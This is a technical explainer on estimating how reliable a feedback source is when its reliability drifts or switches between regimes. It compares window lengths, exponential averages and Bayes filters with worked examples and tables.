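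Zhang tested the idea on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by subtracting 1 from every reward after a period of clean training. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a penalty at every step makes staying upright less worthwhile. The true return ended 30% to 42% below its earlier level, while training continued with no visible breakdown. The variance test would also fail to detect a constant shift, because once the whole window lies after the shift, subtracting 1 from each reward leaves the variance of the prediction errors unchanged.

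Another series used the same random sign reversals as the checkpoint experiment. If a correct sign counts as correct feedback, a reversal probability of 0.3 corresponds to a reliability of 0.7 and an edge of 0.4. The table gives the change in true return after a million steps of such feedback for Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d.

| Reliability | Edge | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −20.7% | +14.5% |
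| 0.5 | 0 | −84.3% | −43.7% |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −98.4% | −98.1% |

The damage was inconsistent while the feedback still pointed the right way on average, and severe once it pointed the wrong way. Again, the updates continued without numerical collapse. Zhang acknowledges that this doesn't prove the policies had settled. These experiments also do not test whether the Monitor-Trust-Regulator design would have detected the problem.

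The evidence is clearer in supervised learning, where the learner receives labels instead of rewards. Zhang selected chest X-rays so that every training image of an enlarged heart came from one camera position and every normal image from another. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but only 39.6% on test images that broke it, because it had learned to rely on the camera position. The labels were correct, so the problem was the choice of examples rather than unreliable feedback, but it could not be detected during training.

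An experiment in *Learning to Trust Experience* supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to recognize the ten digits, but for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps they labeled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The entropy of the network's predictions fell quickly during these steps, so the network was becoming more confident while some of its labels were wrong. After the researchers corrected the labels, entropy stayed low and test accuracy reached about 98%.

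Zhang and colleagues interpret the persistently low entropy as lasting damage from the early labels, but a network that is right 98% of the time should have low entropy. They also found that entropy separated the mislabeled steps from the later ones moderately well, with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the mislabeled steps all came first, and entropy normally falls as a network learns, the score may largely reflect how far training had progressed.

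In the first version of *Stable but Wrong*, which had a different title, Zhang argued more hopefully that learning trajectories reveal the reliability of feedback. Zhang proposed the Monitor-Trust-Regulator design as a way to use these trajectories, but described rapidly switching reliability as a largely open problem. In the October 2026 version, subtitled *When Learning Stabilizes Away from the Truth*, Zhang argues instead that stability is a limited guide to correctness. A separate paper by Zhang and Li (2026), also titled *Stable but Wrong* but subtitled *When More Data Degrades Scientific Conclusions*, makes a similar point about scientific inference.

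The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of corruption they tested. They accept that a learner's internal signals may contain no usable information when an adversary adapts to the learner, and they leave open the question of when such signals are informative enough. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang proves only that stable errors are possible, and still treats stability as evidence of how well the learner is fitting the feedback it receives. Low policy drift is therefore weak evidence that a source is reliable, but a sudden rise in drift can still be a good reason to check the source.

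A few accurate observations can correct a learner's mistake if they come from the right place. In a simulated search for the best of many candidate solutions, Zhang examined 19 runs in which the learner had settled on the wrong region after 332 noisy observations. Five accurate observations from the better region corrected its preference in all 19 runs, while ten from random locations corrected none. However, the experimenter knew in advance which two regions to compare, and a learner with an undetected error would not.

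## Choosing the length of a fixed window

Suppose somebody checks every piece of feedback soon after it arrives, which gives the tracker a steady record of ones and zeros. The designer still has to choose how many of the latest entries to average. If the designer knows how fast reliability changes, a short calculation gives the best compromise between noise and lag. The calculation is different for gradual drift and sudden switches.

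### Steady drift

For our example source, the variance of a single check is 0.09 in the good regime and 0.24 in the bad one, which gives an average of σ² = 0.165. The mean of m independent checks has a variance of σ²/m.

Now let reliability change by v per step, always in the same direction. The estimate lags by (m − 1)/2 steps, so it is off by about vm/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag error:

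E(m) = σ²/m + v²m²/4

The first term falls as the window grows, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the two slopes cancel, at σ²/m² = v²m/2, which gives

m = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3)

If reliability drifts by 0.1 percentage points per step (v = 0.001), the best window holds about 69 checks, and the typical error is 6 percentage points. If it drifts ten times as fast (v = 0.01), the best window holds about 15 checks, and the typical error is 13 points. The exact length matters little. With the slower drift, halving the window raises the typical error from 6 points to about 7, and doubling it raises the error to just under 8.

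Real drift can change direction and speed. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, assume only that the true value moves by at most a fixed amount per step. The best window length again scales inversely with the two-thirds power of that amount, and the error grows with its cube root. They credit Barve and Long with proving that no method can improve on this growth rate.

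*Nonparametric and Regularized Dynamical Wasserstein Barycenters for Sequential Observations* (2022) describes the same tradeoff for a harder task, estimating a whole distribution from a window. The error falls and then rises as the window gets longer, and the window length with the lowest error is longer when change is slower.

### What a switch inside the window costs

The drift formula does not apply to a source whose reliability jumps between 90% and 60%. The task here is to decide which regime the source is in. As in the ten-step example, the rule compares the fraction correct with the midpoint, 0.75, and breaks ties with a coin flip.

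Pambukyan and Nersisyan show that a switch within a window causes an error only half the time on average. A cautious designer who counts every window that contains a switch as an error therefore overestimates these errors by a factor of two.

The argument pairs each window with its mirror image. For example, one window might hold ten checks from a source that was bad for the first two and has been good for the last eight. The rule classifies this source as good 81% of the time, so it is wrong 19% of the time. In the mirror image, the source was good for the first eight checks and has been bad for the last two. The window still holds eight checks from the good regime and two from the bad one, so the rule again classifies the source as good 81% of the time. Because the source is now bad, the rule is wrong 81% of the time, and the two error rates add up to 100%.

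Every position of the switch has such a partner, with the regimes exchanged and the switch at the mirrored position. The average over all positions and both directions is therefore exactly one half, no matter how noisy the checks are. The ten-step example was the special case where the switch falls in the middle.

A window of m checks contains s(m − 1) switches on average. Let P(m) be the error rate when there is no switch, averaged over the two regimes. Pambukyan and Nersisyan's half-window law is then

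error ≤ P(m) + s(m − 1)/2

The law assumes that the checks are independent given the regimes. The regime lengths can follow any pattern, as long as the switching statistics stay the same over time.

They also prove a stronger result for a Markov chain. If the source is in a different regime at the end of the window than at the start, the rule is wrong exactly half the time, no matter how often the source switched in between. Reversing the order of the checks shows why. For a two-state chain, the reversed sequence is as likely as the original. It contains the same number of correct answers, so the rule gives the same verdict, but the current regime is now the other one.

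The loss of one half averages over very different cases. In one simulation with a window of 32 observations, the rule was wrong 87% of the time when the current regime had lasted less than half the window, and 9% of the time when it had lasted longer.

### The best length for the example source

For our source, P(m) is a sum of binomial probabilities. With three checks, for instance, the rule classifies the source as good only if all three are correct. A good source fails this test with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, and a bad one passes it with probability 0.6³ = 22%, so P(3) is 24%. The table adds the effect of switching for three switch rates.

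| Window | Error without a switch | Bound, s = 0.01 | Bound, s = 0.05 | Bound, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 25.4% | 29.4% | 44.4% |
| 7 | 15.4% | 18.4% | 30.4% | over 50% |
| 11 | 10.4% | 15.4% | 35.4% | over 50% |
| 15 | 7.3% | 14.3% | 42.3% | over 50% |
| 19 | 5.2% | 14.2% | over 50% | over 50% |
| 23 | 3.8% | 14.8% | over 50% | over 50% |

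With one switch per 100 steps, the last three windows do about equally well. With one per 20 steps, the bound favors a window of three. With one per five steps, it favors using only the latest check, which means calling the source good whenever its last answer was right.

The lengths in the table are better choices than most of those in between. For example, a window of 16 has a higher error without a switch than a window of 15. The longer window seems to do worse because the midpoint is not the ideal cutoff. The evidence for the two regimes balances when 77.4% of the checks are correct, and rounding to whole checks puts the cutoff closer to that figure for some windows than for others.

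The bound is somewhat too high because it adds the full noise error even for windows that contain a switch. For a window of two with s = 0.2, the error is 27.5% if there is no switch (probability 0.8) and 50% if there is one (probability 0.2). The true error is therefore 0.8 × 0.275 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 32%, compared with a bound of 37.5%. Calculating the true error for longer windows requires a sum over all possible sequences of regimes.

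| Switch rate | Best window by the bound | Its bound | Truly best window | Its true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19 | 14.2% | 19 | 12.4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 29.4% | 7 | 24.2% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 35.0% | 2 | 32.0% |

The bound is therefore a good guide when switches are rare, but it leads to windows that are too short when switches are frequent. Even then, the added error is modest. At s = 0.05, the window of three has a true error of 26.8%, less than three percentage points above the best.

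These figures refer to the regime at the latest check. To judge the next piece of feedback, a learner must also allow for a switch before it arrives. An error of e now becomes s + (1 − 2s)e one step later, which is 13%, 27% and 39% for the three best windows.

The best window length and the resulting error depend on the switch rate per check. Suppose the source gives feedback at every step and switches with probability 0.01 per step, but somebody checks only every fifth answer. The regime then differs between consecutive checks with probability 4.8%. The best window holds about seven checks, spread over more than thirty steps, and the error roughly doubles from 12% to 24%.

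### Resolution time and switches per resolution time

A normal approximation shows how the best window depends on the source, which binomial sums do not. Let Δ be the difference between the regime means, 0.3 for our source. The standard deviation of the window's average, σ/√m, equals Δ when m = σ²/Δ². This value of m is the resolution time, roughly the number of observations needed to tell the regimes apart. For our source it is 0.165/0.09, or about 1.8 observations.

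Multiplying the resolution time by the switch rate gives the expected number of switches per resolution time:

κ = sσ²/Δ²

The best window follows in two steps. The midpoint lies Δ/2 from either mean, which is z = √m Δ/(2σ) standard deviations of the window's average. Without a switch, the error is therefore the upper tail of the normal distribution beyond z. Since m = 4(σ²/Δ²)z², the switching cost sm/2 equals 2κz². The sum of the two is smallest when

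φ(z)/z = 4κ

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Solving this equation numerically for z gives the window length.

For our source at s = 0.01, κ is 0.018, z is 1.57, and the rule gives a window of 18 checks. At s = 0.05, it gives between four and five checks. At s = 0.2, it gives half a check, which in practice means one. These lengths are close to those from the binomial bound.

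Because only κ appears in the equation, sources that look very different can be equally hard to track. If the good regime were 90% and the bad one 85%, the resolution time would be about 44 observations instead of 1.8. That source would be as hard to track at about one switch per 2,400 steps as ours is at one switch per 100 steps.

Pambukyan and Nersisyan checked this scaling with exact calculations for four noise levels. At κ = 0.001, the best window was 28 or 29 resolution times long at every level, and its error was between 1.6% and 1.8%. For our source, this corresponds to a window of about 53 checks when the source switches once in roughly 1,800 steps. The usual window of fifty therefore suits a source whose regimes last thousands of steps. If our source switched once per 100 steps, a window of fifty would give an error of about 18% and a window of a hundred about 27%.

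A simpler formula for very rare switches, m ≈ 8(σ²/Δ²) ln(1/κ), becomes accurate only slowly as κ falls. At s = 0.01, it gives 59 checks for our source, three times too many.

### Why a wrong switch rate costs little

The rule requires the switch rate, which is seldom known exactly. But the error changes slowly around the best length, because lengthening the window there reduces the error from noise about as much as it increases the error from switching.

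Suppose the true switch rate of our source is 0.01. A designer who believes it is 0.005 would choose a window of 26, with a true error of 13.3%. One who believes it is 0.02 would choose a window of 11, with a true error of 14.1%. The best possible error is 12.4%, so being wrong by a factor of two adds less than two percentage points. In Pambukyan and Nersisyan's calculations with Gaussian noise, underestimating the switch rate was safer than overestimating it. For all values of κ up to 0.03, halving κ raised the error by at most a tenth, and doubling it raised the error by at most a quarter.

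The switch rate can be estimated from data in which the regimes are known. The relative error is about one over the square root of the number of switches, regardless of the number of observations. Twenty-five switches give the rate to within about 20%, which is accurate enough for choosing a window, but at s = 0.01 it takes 2,500 steps to observe that many.

The pattern of switching matters more than a small error in the switching rate. Pambukyan and Nersisyan simulated regimes that lasted 100 steps on average, with noise as large as the gap between the means, and used a window of 14.

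| Lengths of the regimes | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as in a Markov chain | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| More regular | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| Bursty, a mixture of short and long | 7.3% | 9.6% |

The bound held in all three cases. With bursty switching, the best window was 19 instead of 14. Switches that come close together fall in the same window, so fewer windows contain a switch. A sensor that usually works but fails several times in quick succession may therefore need a longer window than one chosen from its switch rate alone.

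### Exponential averages

A uniform window gives each of its m observations the same weight and older ones none. An exponential average instead lets the weight fade gradually. After each check y, which is 1 or 0, the estimate r changes to

r_new = βr_old + (1 − β)y

where β is between 0 and 1. An observation made j steps ago has a weight proportional to β^j, and the tracker has to store only one number.

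With β = 0.9, the exponential average has the same noise variance as the uniform window of 19, and its checks have the same average age, nine steps. The two methods are therefore equally good under steady drift. After a sudden switch, the estimate tends to fall on the correct side of the midpoint once checks from the new regime carry more than half the weight. This takes ten steps with the uniform window but seven with the exponential average, because recent checks count for more.

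Pambukyan and Nersisyan compare uniform windows and exponential averages with the Bayes filter, which computes the exact probability of each regime from all past observations but needs the true switch rate and observation probabilities. As switches become rarer, the error of the best uniform window approaches twice that of the filter. For exponential averages, the limiting ratio is at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Both results assume two regimes with Gaussian noise of equal variance, and the second also assumes that switches are equally likely in both directions.

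The ratios are smaller at realistic switch rates. For κ between 0.001 and 0.03, the best uniform window had 1.15 to 1.38 times the filter's error, and the best exponential average had 1.03 to 1.11 times. In four examples with binary observations, like our checks, exponential averages came within about 4% of the filter's error. Replacing a uniform window with an exponential average therefore removes most of the avoidable error for a source with two regimes and rare switches.

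Other weightings can do better still. Pambukyan and Nersisyan show that splitting the weight equally between a short recent block and a longer older block matches the filter in the limit of rare switches. But the advantage appears so slowly as switches become rarer that they do not recommend this weighting for practical switch rates.

Waiting for later observations helps much more. An estimate of how reliable an annotator was last Tuesday, for example, can use observations from before and after that day. In the same simulations, centring the window on the moment being estimated reduced the error by a factor of 1.6 to 3. This is useful for cleaning a set of labels afterwards, but not for a learner that has to act at once.

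### More than two regimes

With three regimes, a window can give an answer that is wrong for both the old regime and the new one. Suppose our source also has a middling regime in which it is right 75% of the time. The boundaries between the three verdicts are then 82.5% and 67.5%. If the source falls from 90% to 60%, the window's average passes through the middle range. It drops below 67.5% only once three-quarters of the window comes from the new regime, whereas half was enough with two regimes.

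With evenly spaced regimes and long windows, Pambukyan and Nersisyan find that a jump across d gaps delays the tracker by 1 − 1/(2d) of a window, which is half a window for a switch between neighbors and three-quarters for a jump that skips one regime. The middling regime also halves the smallest gap, which makes the resolution time about four times as long, so the tracker needs a longer window to tell neighboring regimes apart.

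Jumps alone have a moderate effect on the error. Pambukyan and Nersisyan compared two chains with three regimes and the same switch rate. The best window had an error of 9.5% when the chain moved only between neighboring regimes, and 10.7% when a third of the switches jumped over the middle regime. The best window length was almost the same in both cases.

A single window has to be long enough for the smallest gap, which makes it unnecessarily slow to react to the largest. The Bayes filter detects a large jump faster than a small one because each observation after a large jump is stronger evidence. At a lower switch rate, adding jumps raised the window's error from 1.37 to 1.87 times the filter's.

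### Knowing the regime means in advance

All these results assume that the regime means are known. Our tracker uses a cutoff of 0.75 because we supplied the source's two accuracy rates, 90% and 60%. Pambukyan and Nersisyan leave open how much data a designer needs to estimate these rates from a single record.

A mistake about the gap can matter more than one about the switch rate because the resolution time depends on the square of the gap. Suppose reliability in the bad regime is really 70%. The gap is then 0.2, and the resolution time is 3.75 observations instead of 1.8. A window of 15 with the old cutoff would misjudge an uninterrupted bad regime 30% of the time, instead of 9%. Correcting the cutoff alone would undo little of the increase in overall error, because most of it comes from the regimes being closer together.

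If the regimes in past data are labeled, the designer can find each regime's mean by averaging its data. Otherwise the designer has to infer both the regimes and their means, for instance by clustering. A tracker that only has to report the reliability doesn't need the regime means and can report the window's average, but it will have the same lag after a switch as before.

### Window length on a wireless link

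The U-shaped curve also appears in data that fit neither of these models exactly. *Hybrid Feedback–Guided Optimal Learning for Wireless Interactive Panoramic Scene Delivery* (Wu, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) tested window lengths on a system that streams part of a panoramic video to a viewer. A server predicts where the viewer will look and sends one of four portions of the scene, 60 times per second. A larger portion is more likely to cover what the viewer sees but less likely to arrive before the deadline. A frame succeeds only if the portion covers what the viewer sees and arrives on time.

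The server uses the record of successes and failures to learn which portion works best. Wu and colleagues compared a version that uses the whole record with versions that use only the most recent frames. They measured regret, which here is the number of additional failed frames compared with always sending the single best portion. The table gives the average regret over 90 recordings of 3,000 frames.

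| Window, in frames | Regret |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58.0 |
| 50 | 20.4 |
| 600 | 44.5 |
| No window | 37.2 |

A window of 50 nearly halved the regret, while windows of 5 and 600 did worse than no window. The window of 5 leaves about one transmission result per portion if the server divides its choices evenly, so the server's choice is close to random. The window of 600 discards early evidence but is still too long to follow the changes.

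The failures did come in runs. The correlation between the success of one transmission and the next was 0.35 to 0.39, and it was still 0.11 to 0.23 fifty frames later. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the video, where large frames that miss the deadline tend to follow one another. They suggest that the best window length matches how long these correlations last, but they did not test this. Testing it would require varying the length of the runs and checking whether the best window changes with it.

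The advantage of 50 frames is far too large to be due to chance, but 50 may not be the best length for other systems. All 90 recordings used the same video and the same recorded head movement, and the best length was chosen after the results were known.

Which window works best also depends on how long a change lasts. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), a model retrained on the last 2,000 observations adapted more slowly after a change than one retrained on the last 100, but eventually performed better. A window of 1,000 came second and adapted considerably faster than the window of 2,000. The longest window had time to catch up because the new conditions persisted. If the old conditions had returned soon after the change, the shortest window might well have performed best.

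When the speed of change is unknown or varies, no fixed length is right throughout. Han and colleagues, like Mazzetto and colleagues, therefore use the data to choose the window length at each step.

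## Finding out whether switching is too fast to track

For a source that switches once every five steps, the best fixed window holds two checks and is wrong about the regime 32% of the time. The Bayes filter shows how much a better tracker could reduce that error, because no other tracker using the same checks has a lower error on average. It needs the true switch rate and the true accuracies, which a designer rarely knows, so it is more useful as a benchmark than as a working tracker.

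### How the Bayes filter works

The filter stores a single number, the belief b, which is the probability that the source is in its good regime. Each new check updates b in two steps.

1. Allow for a switch since the last check. The source is good now if it was good and stayed so, or if it was bad and switched, so the belief becomes (1 − s)b + s(1 − b).
2. Take account of the check. Convert the belief to odds, b/(1 − b), and multiply them by 1.5 if the feedback was correct or by 0.25 if it was wrong.

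Each multiplier is the probability of the feedback in the good regime divided by its probability in the bad one. This is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for correct feedback and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for wrong feedback. So it takes between three and four pieces of correct feedback to offset one piece of wrong feedback.

The table follows five checks at two switch rates. The belief starts at 50%, since the source spends half its time in each regime.

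| Check | Before, s = 0.01 | After, s = 0.01 | Before, s = 0.2 | After, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct | 59.8% | 69.1% | 56.0% | 65.6% |
| Correct | 68.7% | 76.7% | 59.4% | 68.7% |
| Wrong | 76.1% | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
| Correct | 44.5% | 54.6% | 37.0% | 46.8% |

For the second check at s = 0.01, the first step gives 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.598. The odds are 0.598/0.402 = 1.49, which the correct answer raises to 2.23, or a belief of 69.1%. At s = 0.2, the first step pulls the belief much further towards 50% each time. After the same five checks, the filter gives the good regime the higher probability at s = 0.01 and the bad regime the higher probability at s = 0.2.

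The filter picks the more probable regime as its estimate of the current one. *Universal Filtering via Hidden Markov Modeling* explains that this is optimal because a choice based on the exact probabilities minimizes the expected loss at every step, and therefore the expected total loss. Another tracker can still do better on a particular record by luck.

### The ceiling on confidence

However long a run of correct feedback lasts, the belief never reaches 100%, because the source may have switched just before the latest check. The belief stops rising when the allowance for a switch cancels the evidence from one more correct answer. If o is the odds of the good regime, this happens when

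o = 1.5 × ((1 − s)o + s) / (so + 1 − s)

The fraction is the odds after the first step. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

so² − 0.5(1 − s)o − 1.5s = 0

The equation's positive solution is 49.5 at s = 0.01, a belief of 98.0%, and 2.58 at s = 0.2, a belief of 72.1%. Replacing 1.5 with 0.25 in the equation gives the floor that belief approaches during an unbroken run of wrong answers.

| Switch rate | Highest belief in good regime | Lowest belief in good regime | Forecast reliability of next answer |
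|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.3% | 60.4% to 89.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.6% | 1.7% | 62.0% to 86.0% |
| 0.2 | 72.1% | 7.5% | 67.4% to 79.0% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% |

The filter can become more certain of the bad regime than of the good one, because wrong answers are stronger evidence than right ones. The forecasts in the last column account for a possible switch before the next answer. At s = 0.2, the forecast is always within eight percentage points of the long-run average of 75%.

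No mixed record can take the belief past these limits. When s is below one half, a higher belief before a check always leads to a higher belief after it, and a correct answer always leads to a higher belief than a wrong one. Replacing any wrong answer in a record with a correct one therefore raises the final belief. Han and Guillén i Fàbregas (2024) prove this in *Fixed-Memory Capacity Bounds for the Gilbert-Elliott Channel* for any two regimes with error rates below one half, and give the limits in closed form. For our source, their formula gives a lowest forecast error rate of 10.9% for s = 0.01 and 21.0% for s = 0.2, matching the table.

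The ceiling is a quick test of whether a planned use makes sense. A learner that relies on the source only when it is at least 80% sure the source is in the good regime would never rely on it at s = 0.2. A longer record would not help, because three correct answers already bring the belief within four percentage points of the ceiling.

### The error when switches are rare

The ceiling limits the belief after the best possible record, but a designer also wants to know how often the filter is wrong. Khasminskii and Zeitouni (1996), in *Asymptotic filtering for finite state Markov chains*, derived the error for rare switches. For two regimes with equal switch rates, it is approximately

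error ≈ (s/2)(1/D_good + 1/D_bad) ln(1/s)

Here D is the average evidence per check for the true regime, measured as the change in the logarithm of the odds. For our source:

D_good = 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25 = 0.226

D_bad = 0.6 ln(1/1.5) + 0.4 ln 4 = 0.311

The formula reflects how long the filter takes to catch up after a switch. Before a switch, the filter typically gives the old regime odds on the order of 1/s. New evidence shifts the log odds at a rate of D per check, so cancelling them takes about ln(1/s)/D checks. At s = 0.01, that is about 15 checks after a switch to the bad regime and 20 after a switch to the good one. With one switch per hundred checks, the filter is wrong about 17.6% of the time.

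This is already too high, because the best fixed window has an error of only 12.4% at that switch rate. The table compares the formula with the filter's error, which is a numerical approximation except in the last row. It also gives κ, the expected number of switches per resolution time.

| Switch rate | κ | Rare-switch formula | Filter's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 2.6% | about 2% |
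| 0.01 | 0.018 | 17.6% | about 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.092 | 57% | about 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 123% | 32% |

An error of 57% would be worse than guessing, and one of 123% is impossible. The formula ignores terms that grow more slowly than ln(1/s) as s approaches zero. At s = 0.2, ln(1/s) is just 1.6, so the ignored terms matter as much as the one it keeps. The formula also assumes that regimes last long enough for the filter to become confident. At s = 0.2, it allows five to seven checks to detect a switch, but the average regime lasts only five.

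In Pambukyan and Nersisyan's calculations with Gaussian noise, the filter's error was 0.94 times the value given by the rare-switch formula at κ = 0.0001, which for our source means one switch in about 18,000 steps. The formula is therefore useful for comparing methods in the limit of rare switching, but not for deciding whether a fast-switching source is worth tracking.

*On filtering of Markov chains in strong noise* (Chigansky, 2005) examines the opposite limit, where the switch rate stays the same and the noise grows. The belief in each regime then concentrates around that regime's long-run share, 50% for our source.

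### When the latest check is all that matters

As switching gets faster, older checks lose influence on the filter's estimate. *Scanning and Sequential Decision Making for Multi-Dimensional Data* (2007) describes a result by Ordentlich and Weissman for a two-state signal with symmetric noise. For some combinations of switch rate and noise, the best estimate of the current state is the latest observation, a rule known as "say-what-you-see".

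Our source also has such a range, from s = 0.36 to s = 0.5. A correct answer makes the good regime more likely than the bad one if the probability of the good regime before the check was above 40%, since 1.5 × 0.4/0.6 = 1. In this range, that probability never falls below 40%, even after a long run of wrong answers. The filter therefore classifies the source as good after every correct answer and bad after every wrong one, and its error is 35%.

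At s = 0.2, the filter classifies the source as good when the last two answers were correct, unless a long run of wrong answers came before them. The two-check window uses almost the same rule, which is why both have an error of 32.0%. Replacing the window with the exact filter therefore brings almost no improvement at this switch rate.

The extreme case is s = 1/2. The first step of the filter then turns any belief into

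0.5b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5

The regime at the next step is an independent coin toss, so no record, however long, helps predict it. The best forecast of the next answer's reliability is always 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%. The latest check still gives some information about the regime at the time of that check.

The record also looks the same as that of a source that is right 75% of the time and never changes, because the answers are independent in both cases. A learner that uses one answer per step can therefore handle the two sources the same way, using the average reliability and treating the errors as ordinary noise.

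### Regimes that change quickly but predictably

The previous case is hard because the switches are random. Frequent switches can be easy to track if they are predictable. If our source is good on every odd step and bad on every even one, it switches twice as often as at s = 1/2, but anyone who knows the schedule can predict its reliability without checking it.

If the observer knows that the regimes alternate but not which came first, they can soon work out the order by comparing the number of correct answers on odd and even steps. This method picks the wrong order about 5% of the time after 20 checks and 1% after 40. The error rate continues to fall because the order stays fixed and every check adds evidence about it. The average over a window of ten checks doesn't reveal the pattern, because each window contains five checks from each regime and the average stays around 75%.

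The Bayes filter can track strict alternation without any changes. When s = 1, its first step swaps the two probabilities, and its second step adds the new evidence. For a Markov chain, tracking is therefore easy when s is close to 0 or 1, and forecasts are worst at s = 1/2. Under strict alternation κ is 1.8, twice its value at s = 1/2, so κ measures difficulty only if switches come at unpredictable times.

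A learner can also predict switches from other things it observes. For example, a robot that measures its posture and speed correctly can anticipate when the optical sensor from the introduction will fail, however often the failures start and stop. A tracker could not do this using only the record of right and wrong rewards.

The timing of real regime switches is often partly regular and partly random. In their simulations of regular and bursty regimes, Pambukyan and Nersisyan also ran a Bayes filter with the right switch rate but the wrong assumption about regime lengths. The uniform window still had 1.18 to 1.28 times the filter's error across the patterns. A filter that used the true pattern of regime lengths could do at least as well as this Markov filter, so the Markov filter's error is not a strict lower limit for such sources.

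### The same limit in a communication channel

Communication engineers have a second way to measure the value of tracking. In the Gilbert-Elliott channel, named after two papers from the early 1960s, a transmission line alternates at random between a good and a bad state. It flips each bit with a low probability in the good state and a higher one in the bad state. With flip probabilities of 10% and 40%, the line's errors have the same probability distribution as our source's errors.

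The channel's capacity is the highest average number of bits per transmission that a code can convey with an arbitrarily small chance of error. A receiver that can predict when errors are likely loses less information to them. Mushkin and Bar-David, whose 1989 paper derived bounds on this capacity, defined the channel's memory as one minus the sum of its two switching probabilities. With equal switch rates it is

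μ = 1 − 2s

The memory is positive when states tend to persist, zero at s = 1/2, and negative when they tend to alternate.

Two extreme cases bound the capacity for our source. If the receiver ignores the states, it faces an error rate of 25% throughout. The capacity is then 1 − h(0.25) = 0.189 bits per transmission, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of an event with probability p. If the receiver always knew the state, the capacity would be the average of 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 and 1 − h(0.4) = 0.029, or 0.280 bits. Perfect knowledge of the state therefore adds 0.091 bits per transmission.

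The capacity equals the lower figure at s = 1/2 and approaches the upper one as s approaches zero. At s = 0.2, the capacity calculated with the Bayes filter is about 0.194 bits, so the record of past errors provides only about 6% of the benefit of knowing the state. At s = 0.01, the record provides roughly 60%.

Han and Guillén i Fàbregas note that no closed formula for this capacity seems to be known, even in the symmetric case, because the next error depends on the whole history. They instead calculate bounds from the last few errors, making the most and least favorable assumptions about everything earlier. One of their examples has a memory of 0.55, close to the 0.6 of our source at s = 0.2. In that example, the bounds from the last five transmissions almost coincided with the simulated capacity, so even an ideal receiver gains almost nothing by looking further back when switching is this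 fast.

### Checking more often

Whether a source switches too fast to track depends on the system of checks. The switch rate in κ is the probability of a switch between consecutive checks, so the designer can change κ by checking the source more or less often.

Checking only 10% of the feedback multiplies κ by about ten, because the source has ten times as many chances to switch between checks. The exact factor is slightly lower, since a later switch can reverse an earlier one. At s = 0.01, with every tenth answer checked, the regime differs between consecutive checks with probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰)/2 = 9.1%, and the highest possible belief in the good regime falls from 98% to 84%.

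Conversely, making n independent checks per step divides κ by n, because averaging them divides the noise variance by n. If an annotator labels ten items at each step, the figures from the ten-step example give an average error of at most 12% at any switch rate, even if the tracker ignores all earlier steps.

The ten checks must concern ten different answers. Asking ten judges whether one answer is correct makes that check more trustworthy, but it still covers only one answer. The errors in the ten answers must also be independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the ten checks reduce the noise only as much as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent checks would.

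More checks cannot remove the uncertainty about the next switch. At s = 0.2, an error of 12% now becomes 27% one step later, and even a learner that knew the present regime for certain would still have an error of 20% at that step. The 12% figure matters for a learner that checks feedback before using it, and the 27% figure matters for one that has to decide in advance whether to consult the source.

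The choice of questions also affects κ. If the source is right on easy questions in both regimes, checking them provides no evidence of a switch. If it is right on harder questions 95% of the time in the good regime and 40% in the bad one, checking those would cut the resolution time from 1.8 checks to about 0.5 and reduce κ by nearly three-quarters. These checks would reveal the regime, but the designer would still need a representative sample to estimate the source's overall reliability.

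A few uninformative checks can do surprisingly little harm. Pambukyan and Nersisyan simulated a random walk whose direction depended on a hidden regime, between walls that forced it to turn back. Up to 21% of the steps started at a wall and gave no information about the regime. A tracker that ignored those steps had a best error of 11.1%, compared with 10.8% without walls. The predicted error would have been 13.3% if the same share of steps were removed from every window. Pambukyan and Nersisyan don't explain the difference.

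### Waiting for later checks

Sometimes the learner can store the feedback, wait for a few more checks, and then estimate the source's regime at the time the feedback arrived. A centred window uses equal numbers of checks from before and after that moment.

Centring the window reduces the number of wrong verdicts a switch causes. With an ordinary window, a switch causes about m/2 wrong verdicts. In a centred window, the regime at the centre always holds the majority unless the switch is exactly at the centre. Noise can overturn that majority only when the switch is close to the centre, because the two regimes then have nearly equal shares of the window.

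The chance of a wrong verdict depends on the noise and on how close the switch is to the centre. If the switch is d steps from the centre, the expected average lies Δd/m on the correct side of the midpoint, and its standard deviation is σ/√m. The chance of an error is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds dΔ/(σ√m). Summing these chances over both sides of the centre gives about 0.8(σ/Δ)√m wrong verdicts per switch.

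| Window | Wrong verdicts per switch, ordinary | Wrong verdicts per switch, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 75 | 37.5 | 9.4 |

These figures apply to our source. Quadrupling the window length quadruples the loss from a switch for the ordinary window but only doubles it for the centred one. Pambukyan and Nersisyan prove a bound with the same square-root scaling. The centred window loses its advantage when regimes are so short that the window often contains several switches.

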